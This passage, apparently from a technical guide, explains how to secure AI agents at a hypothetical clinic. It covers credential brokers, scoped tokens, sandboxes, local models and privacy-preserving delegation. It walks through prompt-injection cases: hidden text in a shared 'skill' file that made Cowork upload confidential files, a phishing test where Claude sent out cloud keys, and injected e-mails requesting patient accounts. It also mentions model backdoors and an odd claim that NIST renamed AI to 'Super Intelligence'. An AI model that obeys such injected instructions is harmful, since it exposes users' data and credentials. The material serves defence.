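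Despite these limits, Anthropic had good reason to argue against relying on narrow tokens, since even a narrow token can do unforeseen damage if it leaks. But hiding a token doesn't reduce what the agent can do with it, so a hidden token needs a narrow scope as much as a visible one.

Some actions should require a person's approval. One Hacker News commenter argued that approval should happen at run time because nobody can predict which commands an agent will choose. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without thinking. The study in which most testers let a dangerous command through supports that worry. The clinic would probably do better to require approval only for large refunds and to show the clerk the amount and the recipient. A prompt that only asks whether an application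 may use the payment key doesn't tell the clerk what refund they are approving.

A broker does even less to protect the records behind a credential. In Infisical's companion product for databases, a gateway keeps the password and the agent connects to a port on its own machine. The agent never sees the password, but it can read any row that the database account can. If the clinic's agent can query every patient, the e-mail that requests fifty accounts still works, and only limits on the records themselves would help.

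### When the key comes back

Even if the key starts outside the sandbox, a service's reply can bring it in. Some services have a test page that repeats a request's headers, the lines that carry information such as the key. Others quote a rejected header in an error message. If the payment service did either, the broker would send out the real key and the reply would carry it into the sandbox. Anthropic says that its substitution works only on outgoing traffic. A broker could search replies for the key and remove it, but the search might miss the key if the service encoded it, much as encoding defeated GitHub's scanner.

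Login services pose a related problem because they return credentials. A program may send a long-term secret to such a service and receive a temporary token in exchange. The broker hides the secret, but the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

Letting the broker replace placeholders in the body of a request is also risky, because the agent's own text goes there. An injected instruction could make the clinic's agent write the placeholder in the free-text note on a refund. The broker would replace it with the real key, the payment service would store the note, and the agent could read the key by retrieving the refund. Anthropic recommends limiting substitution to headers where a service allows it, but if a developer doesn't set this option, the broker substitutes in both headers and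 body.

The list of permitted destinations matters just as much. Anthropic lets a customer mark a credential as "unrestricted" when the destinations are hard to list in advance. If the sandbox can also reach an attacker's server, the agent can send an unrestricted credential's placeholder there, and the broker will replace it with the real key.

Because keys can leak in these ways, it helps if they expire quickly. A token that expired after ten minutes would have been of little use to the thieves HD Moore exposed by planting secrets, though an automated attack could still use one before it expired.

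Revoking an agent's access early may not take effect immediately. Infisical says that revoking a session takes effect within 60 seconds by default. Anthropic checks stored credentials periodically, so a replacement or deletion reaches sessions already running. With OpenAI's vaults, a replacement for a sandbox secret takes effect only in a new session. Deleting the stored copy doesn't stop a running session or cancel the original with the service that issued it. A clinic that suspects a leak should therefore cancel the key at the payment service first.

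Another defence is to bind a token to its holder. An ordinary token is a bearer token, so anyone who has it can use it. With Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a standard that NIST recommends, the program creates a private key and a matching public key. The server that issues the token records a fingerprint of the public key in the token. Each request must then carry a fresh signature, made with the private key, that covers the request's method and address. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature.

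The private key should stay in the broker, because injected code could use it if it were in the sandbox. The broker must therefore create signatures itself, which simple placeholder replacement doesn't do. The payment service also has to support the standard. If it accepts only a fixed key, the clinic will still have a bearer credential, whichever broker it buys.

### The broker as a target

A broker puts the clinic's credentials behind one machine, which decrypts and reads every request, including patients' names. It also holds the signing key for the certificates that the sandbox trusts. Someone who stole that key and could intercept the sandbox's traffic could impersonate any website to the agent. Several commenters on Hacker News raised such concerns. One noted that the proxy takes over checking certificates, which is hard to do correctly. Another had seen agents obtain credentials by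 reverse engineering and wanted the broker on a machine that the agent could not reach.

Infisical changed its design in July 2026. Its *Agent Proxy* describes a successor to the original Agent Vault that fetches secrets from the company's main platform when needed and doesn't store them. The company recommends running this broker on a separate machine in production, and gives the broker and the agent separate identities and permissions. An intruder who copied the broker's disk would find much less than before. But one who controlled the running broker could still request any secret it was allowed to access, unless the vault released keys only after attestation (a hardware-signed statement of which software is running).

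The failure of Anthropic's egress proxy suggests that the danger is real. A broker is still a better place for a key than the sandbox, because it runs a small, fixed program that doesn't take instructions from e-mail, and the clinic can run it on a dedicated machine. But if the clinic also puts credentials that no agent uses behind the same broker, it makes a break-in more damaging for no benefit.

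### Whose agent is it?

Many people give an agent their own password. NIST objects that the service then can't distinguish the agent from the person, so nobody can tell later which of them issued a refund. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, credentials and permissions, and recording which person or system operates it. A clinic could then revoke its billing agent's access without locking out the billing clerk.

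OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, already covers part of this. When a person authorises a program, the service gives the program a token with limited rights, so the program never needs the person's password. An extension called token exchange lets the token name both the person and the agent.

1. The clerk signs in, and the clinic's authorisation server issues a token for the clerk.
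2. When the agent needs to make a refund, the broker presents the clerk's token together with proof of the agent's own identity.
3. The authorisation server checks whether this agent may act for this clerk, and for what purpose.
4. If the answer is yes, it issues a new short-lived token that names the clerk as the person represented and the agent as the one acting. The token is valid only for refunds at the payment service.
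5. The broker attaches the new token to the request. The payment service can record that the agent made the refund on the clerk's authority.

In the second step, the agent must prove its identity, and using another long-lived password would bring back the original problem. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, has the computing platform confirm which program is running and issue it a cryptographic identity. Infisical prefers this kind of identity check where the cloud platform supports it, because there is no permanent credential to store.

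In February 2026, NIST began asking how such standards should apply to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to build and document working examples. They limited it to agents inside organisations, where the owner can see and control more, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They asked the public how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, who may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection.

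The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By November, NIST's web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of the comments and a collection of resources. (The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, in place of "AI".) NIST was still collecting comments, so a clinic can adopt the underlying standards today but has no finished NIST guide to combining them.

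Identity checks also solve only part of the clinic's problem. The record of the patient's $2,000 refund would look correct, because the right agent acted for the right clerk with a valid token. To prevent the refund, the token has to describe the transaction.

### A token for one refund

Ordinary OAuth permissions are broad categories, such as "refunds". Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that NIST points to, let a program ask for permission in much more detail. Suppose the payment service supported it, and a patient had paid $85 twice for one visit. The clinic could obtain a token with these terms:

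```
action:   refund
charge:   1042
payee:    the card that paid charge 1042
maximum:  $85.00 in total
expires:  10 minutes after issue
actor:    billing agent, for the clerk on duty
holder:   the broker's public key
```

The agent finds the duplicate and asks the clinic's application for permission to refund charge 1042. The application looks up the charge itself and confirms that the same card was charged the same amount twice for the same visit. It then requests the token and gives it to the broker. The agent sends its refund request with a placeholder, and the broker adds the token and a signature. The payment service checks the request against every term before moving any money.

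An injected instruction to refund $2,000 now fails because the amount is over the limit, and one to pay a different card fails because the payee doesn't match. A stolen copy of the token won't work on another machine today because the thief can't produce the broker's signature, and by tomorrow it will have expired. The limit is set "in total" because, if it applied to each request separately, an attacker could repeat the refund 50 times in ten minutes and take $4,250.

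The weak point is the decision to issue the token. If the application granted whatever the agent requested, injected text could make the agent request a token for $2,000, and all the later checks would pass. The application has to base this decision on information the attacker can't write, such as the payment service's list of charges. A patient might still deliberately pay twice and get the duplicate payment back, but the clinic wasn't entitled to keep that money.

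The clinic can also cap its losses by limiting how many tokens it issues. If it issues at most *n* tokens a day, each worth at most *m* dollars, the agent can't refund more than *n* × *m* dollars a day, whatever anyone writes to it. Twenty tokens of $100 would limit the loss to $2,000 a day. But a genuine refund above the limit would have to wait for a clerk.

These terms limit the agent's payments, but not the data it can send. If the refund form has a free-text note, the agent could still write a patient's diagnosis in it, so the broker should fill that field with preset text or remove it. If the payment service accepts only a fixed key, the broker has to check each request and enforce the amount, payee and time limits itself. This gives the same protection against the agent, but the key itself is unrestricted, so an intruder in the broker could use it without those limits.

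A broker leaves the ratings for records and context as they were in the sandbox. For the payment key, the result depends on who runs the broker:

| Where the payment key sits | Injected text | The model's own mistakes or misconduct | A careless or deceived user | The operator | Another customer on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Settings file in the sandbox** | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses | No | Yes |
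| **Broker run by the agent's provider** | Mostly: prevents most copying, but misuse depends on the key's limits | Mostly: same limits | Mostly, unless the user pastes in the key | No | Yes |
| **Broker on the clinic's own machine** | Mostly: same limits | Mostly: same limits | Mostly, unless the user pastes in the key | Yes | Yes |

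## Running the agent's tools on the owner's machines

A broker on the clinic's own machine keeps the payment key away from the cloud company. Local execution extends this to the clinic's files and programs, while a hosted model still decides what to do next. (Running the model locally too is a separate decision.)

Companies can run Anthropic's coding agent on their own servers. According to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, copies of the code, secrets and any files that a session creates or changes then stay with the company, while prompts, answers and tool results go to Anthropic. Anthropic also stores the transcript so that people can resume a session on another device.

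How much data leaves the owner's machine therefore depends on how the agent does its work. Suppose the clinic wants to find duplicate charges in a spreadsheet of 10,000 payments. The agent might open the spreadsheet, which sends every row it reads to the model service. Or it might write a program that searches the spreadsheet on the clinic's machine and prints three suspected duplicates. The service then receives those three, plus whatever the agent read to learn the layout. A sandbox permits both methods, and Anthropic says that isolation does not change what the agent sends to the model.

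### A sandbox built from the operating system

Claude Code normally runs on a developer's own computer. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, users were approving requests without much thought, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. Users approved 93% of requests, though that rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most of what a coding agent asks for is harmless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent more often once it was working, which only helps if they notice a problem in time.

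Anthropic responded by letting most commands run without asking for permission, within limits that the operating system enforces. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and on Linux it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a program a restricted view of the machine. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a command runs as follows.

1. The model writes a command, and Claude Code starts it in the sandbox. Any program that the command starts has the same limits.
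2. The command can read almost the whole computer but can write only in the project's folder.
3. Its network traffic goes to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy's list of permitted domains is empty at first, and Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new one.
4. If the limits make a command fail, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The user has to agree, and an administrator can remove this option.

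Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

According to the same announcement, a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal a user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. But the documentation shows that, by default, commands can still read those keys and the file of Amazon cloud credentials, so only the network limits stop an attacker from getting them. Commands also inherit any credentials in the environment variables by default. Administrators who know about these gaps can close both.

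The sandbox covers only commands. Claude Code's file tools and any local tool servers run outside it, under the ordinary permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless an administrator has configured it to stop instead. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the same sandbox.

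### The phished employee

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent an employee's Amazon keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, which shows why these settings matter. All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often phishing works in general. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the upload no matter who asked for it. The sandbox's default settings would have let Claude read the credentials. Claude Code would have asked the employee about the unfamiliar domain before the upload, but someone who had just agreed to run a colleague's prompt might well have clicked "allow". A clinic should set Claude Code to refuse unlisted domains without asking and to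 block access to folders that contain credentials.

After the exercise, someone shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The team added a unique string to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### A virtual machine with selected folders

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, is for people who can't be expected to judge a command-line instruction. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer that has its own Linux kernel and file system. The user chooses which folders appear there, and can make them read-only or allow changes but not deletions. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a token that works only for that session and that Anthropic can revoke separately.

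The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent, including the harness, inside a virtual machine. No program outside it could grant an exception, so neither a persuasive prompt injection nor a tired user's approval could let a command run outside the virtual machine. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic therefore moved the harness out and left only code execution inside.

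According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, file reading and writing, web access and local tool servers now run directly on the computer, where the application checks permissions. Shell commands and Claude's programs still run in the virtual machine. Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact. That is reasonable for code, but for file access the clinic now relies on the application's own checks instead of the hypervisor. Pluto Security points out that when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop.

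### Files sent to an approved address

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack that worked without breaking out of the virtual machine.

1. The victim gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, including loan estimates.
2. The victim also uploaded a Word file that a stranger had shared online. It posed as a "skill", a set of instructions that teaches Claude a task. The attacker had hidden further instructions in it, in one-point white text on a white background.
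3. When the victim asked Cowork to analyse the documents with this skill, Claude read the hidden text.
4. The text told Claude to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's file service, and supplied the attacker's own Anthropic key for the purpose.
5. The proxy that controlled outgoing traffic saw Anthropic's address, which Cowork needs in order to work, and let the request through.

The file, which contained partial social security numbers, arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. Cowork had not asked the victim to approve anything. This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in a second test the larger Opus 4.5 sent out customer records the same way. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

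Anthropic then added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, which reads requests to Anthropic's address and passes only those that carry that machine's own session token, so it rejects the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, presumably because the fetch could carry data out. Anthropic explains that its servers couldn't make this check themselves because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that gained full control of the machine could probably interfere with it.

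This attack led Anthropic to treat allowing an address as allowing every function available there. For any service where strangers can open accounts, such as GitHub or a file-sharing site, the clinic's rule should therefore specify the account and the permitted operations as well as the address.

Claude Code's built-in proxy can't enforce such a rule because it doesn't decrypt traffic and checks only the domain name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name a permitted domain and then reach a different one at the same hosting company, which is called domain fronting. A company that uses Claude Code can substitute its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

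### Sandboxes on a company's own servers

The clinic may prefer to run its billing agent on a server, so that it doesn't depend on a clerk's computer. Since May 2026, Anthropic has let customers run the sandbox for Managed Agents themselves, while Anthropic still runs the harness. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains this arrangement.

1. The clinic starts a session, and Anthropic puts it in a queue.
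2. A program on the clinic's server, called a worker, checks the queue over an outgoing connection and claims the session.
3. The model requests a tool call. The worker runs it on the clinic's server and sends back the result.
4. The model reads the result and requests the next call.

Because the worker always opens the connection, the clinic's firewall can refuse all incoming traffic. The files and programs stay on the server, but tool inputs and results still go to Anthropic, which keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it. Anthropic also hosts the agent's long-term memory, and the worker holds only a copy during the session. Managed Agents is ineligible under HIPAA even with this arrangement. Anthropic also offers a version in which the customer runs the whole service, including the harness.

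The clinic becomes responsible for security inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Security model* warns that without network restrictions, malicious code there can contact any outside host. The worker needs a key to collect work from the queue. If the clinic runs several agents from one queue, code that stole this key might collect other agents' sessions, so Anthropic recommends separate queues for groups that don't trust each other. Anthropic can't tell when a customer's key has leaked. Some customers rent the sandbox from a company such as Cloudflare or Modal, which saves work but means an outside operator could again read the files.

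A tunnel lets the hosted agent query the clinic's database when the database sits behind a tool server that nobody can reach from the internet. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes a connection that uses two programs inside the customer's network.

1. The first program opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic.
2. When the model calls the database tool, Anthropic encrypts the request for the clinic's proxy and sends it through that connection.
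3. The proxy, which is the second program, decrypts the request with a key that only the clinic has. It checks that the destination is in a permitted range and forwards the request to the tool server.
4. The tool server checks the agent's authorisation and runs the query, and the answer goes back through the tunnel.

Cloudflare can see when the clinic sends data and how much, but not what it contains. Anthropic reads both the query and the answer. Tunnels are still a research preview, with no promise that they will stay available. OpenAI offers a similar connection, described in its *Secure MCP Tunnel*.

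A tunnel keeps outsiders from connecting to the database, but an attacker who can inject instructions into the agent's input doesn't need to connect to it. If instructions in an e-mail lead the agent to request fifty patient accounts, the request passes through the tunnel like any other. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* advises customers to make each tool server expose only the tools and data needed for its purpose.

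### OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source system for running existing agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on one computer or across a company's servers. NVIDIA argues that an agent whose safeguards run in its own process is in effect policing itself, and an attacker who controls the agent may be able to switch them off. OpenShell therefore enforces its rules from a separate program, the supervisor.

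According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, OpenShell's supervisor starts first and fetches the rules from a central gateway. It then blocks access to unlisted folders, removes privileges the agent doesn't need, and starts the agent. All ordinary network traffic then passes through a proxy that checks which program sent each request, where the request is going and what operation it involves. NVIDIA says the supervisor also acts as a credential broker for requests that pass the checks.

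In NVIDIA's technical description, the supervisor runs outside the agent's process but inside the same sandbox, so an agent that escaped its process might get close to the real credentials. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* describes a product that isolates the agent more strongly by giving every run its own micro-VM and keeping both the supervisor and the credentials outside it.

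When a rule blocks an agent's work, the agent can propose a change to the rule. If a person had to judge every proposal, approval fatigue would return, so OpenShell includes a tool that uses formal logic to check whether the new permissions would exceed preset limits. If so, the tool gives an example of a forbidden action that the change would allow.

NVIDIA tested OpenShell with agents that tried to gain write access to a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions on proposed changes and wrongly approved one that included write access. OpenShell rejected the malformed proposal before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The result supports having a fixed check behind a fallible reviewer, but it comes from only nine hours of NVIDIA's own testing. The agents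 were also trying to change data, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could have copied private data out.

### The price of running it locally

A misbehaving agent can do more damage on the clinic's computers than in a remote sandbox, where it starts with the files someone has uploaded. On a clerk's computer it may find saved passwords, and on a server behind the firewall it may reach machines that an outsider can't.

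Even opening a folder can be dangerous. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted a folder. In the most direct case, an attacker put a settings file in a project that a developer then downloaded. Claude Code read the file at start-up and ran the attacker's command. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes such files.

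Stronger isolation also makes the agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which checks each computer for signs of an intruder. This software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect the programs inside. Administrators can export a log of events, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Its architecture overview says that Cowork's activity does not appear in audit logs or compliance exports. A clinic that has to show who opened a patient's record would need to log access at the database.

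NVIDIA proposes to address this by monitoring the agent from separate hardware. IT-Online describes Sentry, NVIDIA software that runs on an additional processor in the server. NVIDIA says it can stop an agent within milliseconds of the agent leaving its permitted boundary. A small clinic is unlikely to own such a server. It may also lack the staff for a simpler arrangement, since Anthropic tells customers who host Claude Code sessions themselves to assign engineers to set-up and maintenance, and recommends its own hosting for most companies. Anthropic sells that hosting, but the advice is probably right for a clinic without a technical team.

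If the clinic does have the staff, and combines a restricted local sandbox with a broker on a separate machine of its own, it gets the following protection:

| | Injected text | The model's own mistakes or misconduct | A careless or deceived user | The operator | Another customer on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credentials** (key in the clinic's broker) | Mostly: misuse depends on the key's limits | Mostly: same limits | Mostly, unless the user pastes in the key | Yes | Yes |
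| **Records** (files and database on the clinic's machines) | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses, not replies | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses, not replies | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses, not replies | Partly: hides only what the agent doesn't read | Yes |
| **Context** (text sent to the model) | No | No | No | No | No: depends on the model service |

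## Running the model locally

When the clinic hosts only the agent's tools, the context still goes to the company that runs the model. If the clinic also runs the model on its own hardware, the patient's letter, her account and the draft reply can all stay in the building. No model company can then log them or lose them in a data breach. Other companies that handle the data, such as a mail host, still have their copies.

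Running the model locally doesn't stop the attack by an e-mail with hidden instructions. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) study agents that run entirely on people's own devices, and they still assume that a language model can't reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted input. A local model that follows the hidden instructions can still put fifty accounts in a reply, and the data can also leak through any open connection to the web.

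### Fitting a model into memory

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. To run at a useful speed, the computer has to hold all of them in fast memory, usually on a graphics card. The space they need is easy to work out:

```
bytes for the weights = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8
```

A model with 35 billion parameters takes 70 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, a common format for published models. Compressing each weight to 4 bits reduces this to 17.5 GB but loses some accuracy. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each word, which makes them faster, but all the weights still have to fit in memory.

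The context needs memory too. For every token (a word or part of a word) that the model has read, it keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a standard design, each layer of the model stores one key and one value for each of several parallel units called heads:

```
bytes for the cache = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head
                        × bytes per number × tokens
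```

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, with 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. Storing both keys and values at 2 bytes per number takes 131,072 bytes per token. A context of 32,768 tokens takes about 4.3 GB, slightly more than the model's weights at 4 bits, and a context four times as long takes about 17 GB. This matters for agents because their context grows with every tool result. Abdollahi and colleagues add that the cache encodes the meaning of everything the model has processed, so the clinic has to guard it as carefully as the records.

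### Buterin's laptop

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has tried to do without hosted models as far as possible. Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, reports these speeds for two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Machine | Memory | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|
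| Laptop with Nvidia 5090 | 24 GB | 90 tokens a second | Does not fit |
| Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

The formula explains the gap in the table. At 4 bits, the larger model needs 61 GB. The smaller one fits into 24 GB only at about 5.5 bits per weight or less, even without counting the cache, so Buterin must be running a compressed version. He finds anything slower than 50 tokens a second annoying. A clinic might not mind a slower speed, since patients don't expect a billing answer within the minute. A 500-token reply takes about 6 seconds at 90 tokens a second and 28 seconds at 18.

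A program on the laptop serves the model in a form that software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can use, including Claude Code. The agent runs in a bubblewrap sandbox and sees one folder plus any files that Buterin adds. It has no direct access to e-mail or to the messaging service Signal. A separate program holds those accounts and enforces two rules:

1. The agent may read messages, and may send messages to Buterin, without asking.
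2. If the agent writes to anyone else, the program opens a confirmation window and waits for Buterin to approve the message.

Injected text therefore can't make the agent mail private data to a stranger unless Buterin approves it. (His post includes a joke example of such an attack, a line telling any language model that reads it to send away its owner's cryptocurrency.) Buterin wants both the model and the person to agree before any risky action, hoping that they make different mistakes. When he tried to have his agent send a scam e-mail, the model refused the first time and warned him the second time. That is encouraging, but someone with forty replies to approve could still let a bad one through out of habit.

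Web searches can also reveal private information. Buterin keeps a copy of Wikipedia and a collection of manuals on disk so that the agent needs fewer searches, but he hasn't yet routed the remaining ones through an anonymity network. He suggests letting only agents without internet access see private messages. The clinic could do this fairly easily, because its billing agent needs the mail server, the database and the credential broker, but not the web. Buterin also advises limiting the data attached to cryptocurrency payments, because that data could carry private information out, as the clinic's refund note could.

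The model itself is another risk, because its makers could have trained in a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger. Most open models come without their training data and code, so the clinic would have trouble finding a backdoor. Blocking the network limits what it could do. Buterin suggests that people who can't afford the hardware could share a machine with friends, but whoever runs that machine would then be an operator. He warns readers not to assume that his tools are secure.

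### What the smaller model can't do

Buterin's 35-billion-parameter model wrote a flashcard program and a game of Snake on the first try. But it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km; the correct figure is 2,768 km. It also repeatedly failed to write a difficult cryptographic function, which Claude got right on the first try. He concludes that laptop models can already transcribe, summarise and translate well, but aren't strong enough to work on code unattended.

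Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PAAC*, measured the gap on agent tasks. They compared Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop, with Google's hosted Gemini 3 Flash. Two of their three test sets simulate customer service at an airline and a shop, where the agent looks up bookings or orders and has to follow the company's rules, much as a billing agent would. The third, GAIA, consists of open-ended questions that require several tools. Without any privacy protection, the two models completed these shares of the tasks:

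| Test | Qwen3-4B, local | Gemini 3 Flash, hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 49.3% | 88.7% |
| Shop service | 37.7% | 59.6% |
| GAIA (20 tasks) | 5.0% | 48.3% |

A clinic choosing a model in late 2026 would face a somewhat different gap between local and hosted models. Buterin's laptop can hold a model almost nine times the size of Qwen3-4B, which should narrow the gap. But the best hosted models are stronger than Gemini 3 Flash, which is built for speed and low cost. The gap is also much smaller for simple requests than for long chains of tool calls, so a local model could draft letters well before the clinic should trust it to issue refunds.

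A small model may also be easier to trick, as Claude Haiku 5.5 was. Unless the clinic has test results for the exact local model it plans to run, it should assume the model is easier to hijack than a leading hosted one and restrict the model's tools accordingly.

### Asking a hosted model for help

The clinic could also use both kinds of model. A local model would read the private text and do the simpler work, then consult a hosted model without passing on everything it knows. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, named this "privacy-conscious delegation" and built an early version. For a letter of apology to a patient, it would work like this:

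1. The clerk asks for a letter to Maria Lopez of 12 Elm Street, apologising for charging her twice.
2. The local model rewrites the request without the private details, for example as "Write a letter apologising to a patient for a duplicate charge."
3. The hosted model answers the rewritten request.
4. The local model combines this answer with the original request and puts the name and address back.

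The researchers measured leakage as the share of private items in the original request that remained in the rewritten one. They used an automatic search to tune the local model's instructions on one set of requests, then tested the system on 237 other real requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the hosted one, 7.5% of private items leaked, and a language model rated 85.5% of the answers at least as good as ChatGPT's original answers.

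Llama alone scored 81.5% without leaking anything to a hosted model, so delegation gained only four points and leaked some data. GPT-4o-mini scored 88.2% on the full requests but 77.2% after simple redaction, which is below Llama alone. The judge agreed with human raters only about two-thirds of the time, so a difference of four points may not mean much. For everyday requests like these, the clinic might reasonably skip the hosted model.

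Another early system, Minions, divides the work differently. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, wanted to cut the cost of questions about long documents, and had the local model do the reading:

1. The hosted model sees the question but not the document. It writes a program that cuts the document into pieces and pairs each piece with a simple instruction, such as "find the date of the last blood test".
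2. The local model carries out these small jobs in parallel and gives no answer where a piece contains nothing relevant.
3. The hosted model receives the remaining answers. It either combines them into a final answer or sets another round of jobs.

On questions about long medical records, the local Llama 3.1 8B answered 46.8% correctly on its own, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 74.8%. Together they reached 74.0%, and the average cost per question fell from 30 cents to 5 cents. A simpler version, in which the two models simply exchanged messages, cost even less but reached only 63.5%, because the small model struggled with long texts and instructions with several parts.

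Narayan and colleagues say they don't address privacy, and they give no leakage figure. The full record stays on the clinic's machine, but the hosted model receives the facts the local model extracts, which are the ones that matter most for the question. Biderman, Narayan and Ré later built a version of the chat that sends encrypted messages to an enclave, described in *Mind the Trust Gap*.

### Delegation for agents

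An agent sends many requests during a task, so it has many chances to leak sensitive data. *Privacy-R1* (2025), which rewards good results to train a local model to delegate, therefore counts an item as leaked if it appears in any message sent to the hosted model.

Tool calls make rewriting harder, because they need exact values. A request to refund "a recent charge" is safe to send but useless to the payment service. Yuan and colleagues adapted PAPILLON to their three sets of agent tasks, with the small Qwen3-4B as the local model, and found that it leaked between 87% and 95% of private items. Their own system, PAAC, replaces each item with a label that shows its role:

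1. The local model marks the private items in the task, following a checklist that the user can edit. An ordinary program replaces each one with a label such as BALANCE or RENT and keeps the list of real values on the device.
2. The hosted model plans the next step with the labels and writes a tool call, for example to subtract RENT from BALANCE.
3. The program on the device puts the real values back and runs the tool.
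4. The local model condenses the result into a few findings. The device replaces the private items in these with labels and sends them to the hosted model.
5. The loop ends when both models judge the task complete.

Under the strictest checklist, PAAC completed 64.0% of the airline tasks, 58.5% of the shop tasks and 31.7% of GAIA. These rates are far higher than the local model's alone, but the airline and GAIA rates are well below those of the unprotected hosted model. Between 16% and 20% of private items still leaked. That figure includes only exact copies, so it leaves out labels such as DIAGNOSIS, even though they reveal that the patient has a diagnosis.

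A delegating agent also has a permanent connection to an outside company. In PAPILLON, the only safeguard on that connection is a language model that may be reading hostile mail. PAAC is safer here because the ordinary program keeps masking every value already on its list, whatever the local model does later. However, the list doesn't protect values that arrive afterwards. If an injected instruction made the agent fetch fifty accounts halfway through a task and made the local model mark nothing in them as private, most of their contents could reach the outside company in the findings.

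In *PrivScope*, Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that searches for medical providers, a task close to the clinic's work. They found that the local agent disclosed three kinds of unnecessary detail: information left over from earlier tasks, information unrelated to the search, and information more exact than the search required. Their filter keeps identifiers on the device, removes what the hosted model doesn't need and blurs the rest, so that a street address becomes a neighbourhood and an exact date becomes a week. In 100 simulated searches, the filter reduced an attacker's re-identification rate from 64.3% to 23.1%. The attacker still succeeded in almost a quarter of cases with every direct identifier held back, which points to a problem that better redaction won't fix.

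### The patient without a name

Suppose the clinic finds two charges for one scan, and the local model can't determine whether the second is a mistake. The local model removes the patient's name, address and account number and sends this prompt to a hosted model: "A 34-year-old woman in our town is expecting twins and has two charges for the same scan. Is one a duplicate?"

The number of people who fit a description is roughly the population multiplied by the share who have each trait, given the traits before it:

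```
k = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ ...
```

If the town has 50,000 people and 0.8% of them are pregnant, that leaves 400 people. If 3% of those are expecting twins, 12 remain. If one in fifteen of those is 34 years old, the expected number of matches is 0.8, so the patient is probably the only one. Anyone in the town who knows her could recognise her from the question, and so could anyone who can match it against other records.

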